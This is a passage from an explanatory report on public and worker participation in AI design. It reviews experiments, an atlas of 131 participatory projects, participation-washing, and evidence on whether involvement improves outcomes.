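In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, written mainly by its own staff. The company said it had asked outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology for comments. Experts can comment on a long, carefully argued document more easily than 1,000 people can vote on it sentence by sentence. But the change also moved influence from a sample of the public to people the company had picked, even though the company's experiment had found little downside to letting the public write the principles.

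### Prompting designers with ethical theories

Instead of inviting an ethicist, a company could also teach its designers some ethics. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested this with 71 master's students in information systems. Each student planned one of three products: an app that assigns work to bicycle couriers, a talking teddy bear with sensors, or a service that connects patients with doctors online.

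The students first had about six hours of lectures on innovation and drew up a product roadmap, the plan companies usually make of which features they will add and when. They then had six hours on ethics and examined the same product through three theories. For utilitarianism, they listed the benefits and harms to everyone affected. For virtue ethics, they asked how the product might change people's character over time, and for deontology, which of their own moral rules it might break. The researchers counted only ideas that a student had not already had in an earlier step.

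| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | New ideas from the ethical theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas connected with a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Groups of people affected | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Kinds of value (social, economic, technical and so on) | 2.1 | 4.3 |

None of the students' roadmaps mentioned any way the product could hurt people. When they used the theories, the students wrote that couriers might feel exhausted or powerless and that a child who always played with a digital toy might become less creative. Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that the theories brought out individual and social values that ordinary planning tends to miss.

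The students were asked about harms in the ethical exercise but not in the roadmap exercise. A fair test of the theories would have included a third exercise in which they simply answered, "Who could this hurt, and how?" They also did the ethical exercise second, when they already knew the product, and it had three separate prompts. Ignoring repeated ideas makes the comparison stricter, but it can't correct for extra time and practice. The experiment shows that designers can think of harms when asked, but not how much philosophy they need to do it.

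A longer list of harms may not change a design. Bednar reports in a doctoral dissertation that the participants remained optimistic about the products and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down themselves. If people can set aside their own objections, a company can too. No courier took part to supply first-hand knowledge of the work.

### Where in a project people take part

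*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents the largest collection of projects, an atlas of 131 that are mainly public, civic and humanitarian. In each, affected people or front-line staff had a documented way to influence decisions about an AI system. Mushkani recorded the stages at which they took part, and many projects involved them at more than one.

| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
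|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Collecting data | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Training the model | 16 | 12% |
| Developing the model | 9 | 7% |

People therefore often help decide what a system is for and judge it afterwards, but seldom help build the model itself. One reason is cost. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, point out that training a large general-purpose model can cost more than a billion dollars, which no community can pay. They recommend that participants concentrate on systems that other organisations build on top of such models, where knowledge of a particular job or place matters more. Most systems in this report's earlier cases are of that kind or smaller.

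Technical decisions can still have large effects on people. The cut-off score in Amsterdam's pilot, for example, contributed to too many investigations. Few welfare recipients would want to tune a model, but they could reasonably ask how many innocent people each possible cut-off would flag. The food charity's participants trained models with no background in programming, because the researchers turned the technical question into a choice between two pantries.

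Mushkani warns against reading the atlas as a census. About half of its cases come from North America and Europe, and Mushkani searched mainly in English and German. The atlas also builds on an earlier review by Magaña and Shilton, which compared the participatory methods that 95 projects used to make AI trustworthy. Agreement between the two reviews would be weak confirmation, because they share most of their cases.

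### How much power participants get

The atlas classes 39 projects as led by communities and only six as public consultation, which suggests that participants have considerable influence. Other reviews found that participants had much less influence. Delgado and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Elmqvist and colleagues, analysed published research and interviewed people who build AI. They found that most participation came after developers had made the main technical decisions, and that projects varied widely in whether participants could make decisions or only supply ideas to designers. Corbett and colleagues (2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and found that most projects informed or consulted people, which puts them on its lower rungs.

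The reviews contradict each other less than they seem to. Mushkani's atlas excluded projects in which people only tested a product or supplied data without influencing decisions, so it left out most token cases. It shows what serious participation looks like, but not how common it is. A year earlier, *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) concluded from the literature that most participation was brief or confined to one phase, and that experts kept control of defining the problem. The two reviews can both be right because people can take part in a stage without controlling it, as when residents attend a workshop about the problem and experts then write the definition.

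Mushkani and colleagues also held four workshops in Montreal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. They supported giving communities a right of veto at several points in a project. One participant said budgets must cover childcare and travel, or monthly meetings would not last. Unions have an advantage here because they can pay representatives or negotiate time off for them.

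### Participation-washing

A company is participation-washing when it presents people as partners in a decision they had little power to influence. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano, describes this problem and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels pictures to prove she is not a robot is working, usually unpaid and often without knowing it, for the company that trains its software on her answers. A resident who attends one workshop is being consulted. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which people gain some power over the system.

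Sloane and her colleagues object to companies that take people's labour or advice and then describe it as justice. This can leave participants worse off than if nobody had asked them, because they have given up their time and the company can answer critics by pointing to their involvement. Sloane and her colleagues want organisations to recognise participation as work, adapt it to its setting and keep a public record of attempts that failed. The public record is a good idea because organisations have little reason to publicise a process that went badly.

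Participation sometimes has little influence even when the organisers mean well. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that tried to avoid participation-washing. In two workshops, 14 members of the public, including a priest, students and retired people, used Lego, modelling clay and scrap paper to build models of AI assistants they would like. The researchers showed the models to officials, engineers and charities at a third workshop to find out whether the assistants could be built, but none of the original participants was there to explain the models. Schneiders and colleagues now think that the same people should stay involved throughout, which is harder to organise and includes fewer people.

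Another reply is that large-scale participation can produce real benefits. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project in which contributors, many without formal training, helped to build machine translation for more than 30 African languages. This was labour, in Sloane's terms, but the contributors also took part in the research and got tools for languages that companies had neglected. Whether labour is exploitative depends on what people get for it and whether they agreed to it, so participation can be both "work" and "justice".

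People can feel heard without changing anything, so a written record is a better test of a participation process than participants' satisfaction. Mushkani proposes that any account of participation state at what stage it happened, who took part, which decisions they could affect and how their input reached those decisions. OpenAI's 2025 survey would do fairly well by this standard, because the company published changes that followed from it. A statement like Starship's about its delivery robots, that it "worked with many community organisations", would not meet the standard.

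### Whether taking part leads to better results

Researchers have studied for decades whether involving users makes ordinary software more successful. In *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (2015), Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi reviewed 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. Of these, 52 reported a positive effect, 12 reported a negative one, and 23 were unclear. Bano and Zowghi concluded that the relationship is indirect and depends on other factors, such as which users take part and when.

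A count like this gives a survey of 30 people the same weight as a study of 300 projects, and it doesn't measure the size of the benefit. Editors may also prefer positive results. But among the studies with a clear answer, positive results outnumber negative ones by more than four to one, so editors would have to be more than four times as likely to publish a positive result for that preference to explain the whole difference. Involving users therefore usually seems to help somewhat. However, these studies tend to define success as users being satisfied with the system or using it, which is little evidence of how the system affects anyone else. If a shop involved its managers in designing software to monitor its cashiers, the managers might well be satisfied with it whether or not it was good for the cashiers.

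Environmental policy provides better evidence about the public. In *Does Stakeholder Participation Improve Environmental Governance?*, Jens Newig and colleagues (2023) analysed 305 public decisions on matters such as water and land use in 22 Western democracies. They used published case studies to score each decision on how intensively participants communicated, how much power they had over the decision and how widely they represented the groups concerned. Together these features accounted for up to a quarter of the variation in how strongly the decisions protected the environment. Participants' power was the most consistent predictor of strong protection.

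This finding supports Arnstein's view that the degree of power matters, and it counts against the idea that companies lose nothing by stopping at consultation. But there are reasons to be cautious about applying it to AI. Officials may hand over power mainly where the dispute is mild and a strong agreement is likely anyway. The study also measured what the decisions required, the first of the three checks, and a strict plan for a river does not guarantee clean water. Outsiders can score environmental protection in every case, but couriers, customers and restaurants would not agree on what a strong decision about a courier app looks like.

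### Tests without unions

None of the three experiments included a union, an ethics board or an advocacy group. The food charity worked with volunteers who answered an email, Anthropic with a sample of the public, and Bednar and Spiekermann with students who received course credit. Random citizens and individual users are much easier to recruit than a union, but they can't strike or take a case to arbitration.

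The researchers had also agreed in advance to use what the participants gave them, so these experiments test information, the quantity v in the rule for choosing between designs A and B. They can't show what happens when a requirement costs the company money and it would rather refuse, as in most of the conflicts in this report, from the Marriott strike to Axon's drone. An organisation willing to run a public experiment on participation is probably also unusually willing to listen.

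In all three cases, the people who developed a method also judged whether it had worked. Several researchers behind the public constitution worked at Anthropic, the WeBuildAI team evaluated its own framework, and Bednar and Spiekermann tested an approach they had proposed. They were open about many of their limitations, and the first two teams used measures that are hard to manipulate, such as distances and benchmark scores. But judging by the published record, no independent group has repeated any of the three experiments with new participants.

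Long-run results are even scarcer. Mushkani could find an end date for only 29 of the 131 projects in the atlas, which records who took part and how, but not whether they fared better. The German study of works councils is a rare exception, with a comparison group and three years of data on people's jobs, but it includes almost no information on how the councils influenced the robots.

A study linking union involvement in design to its outcomes would follow a single technology through many workplaces, some where a union shared in the design and some where none did. Few unions would accept random assignment to decide whether their members get a say, but they might accept a random order in which every site gets joint design within two years and some start sooner. Researchers could then compare the early and late sites on injuries, pay, staff turnover and customer service. They would need to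 record each side's demands before the system arrived, because the company and the union both have an incentive to claim credit afterwards for the ideas that succeeded.
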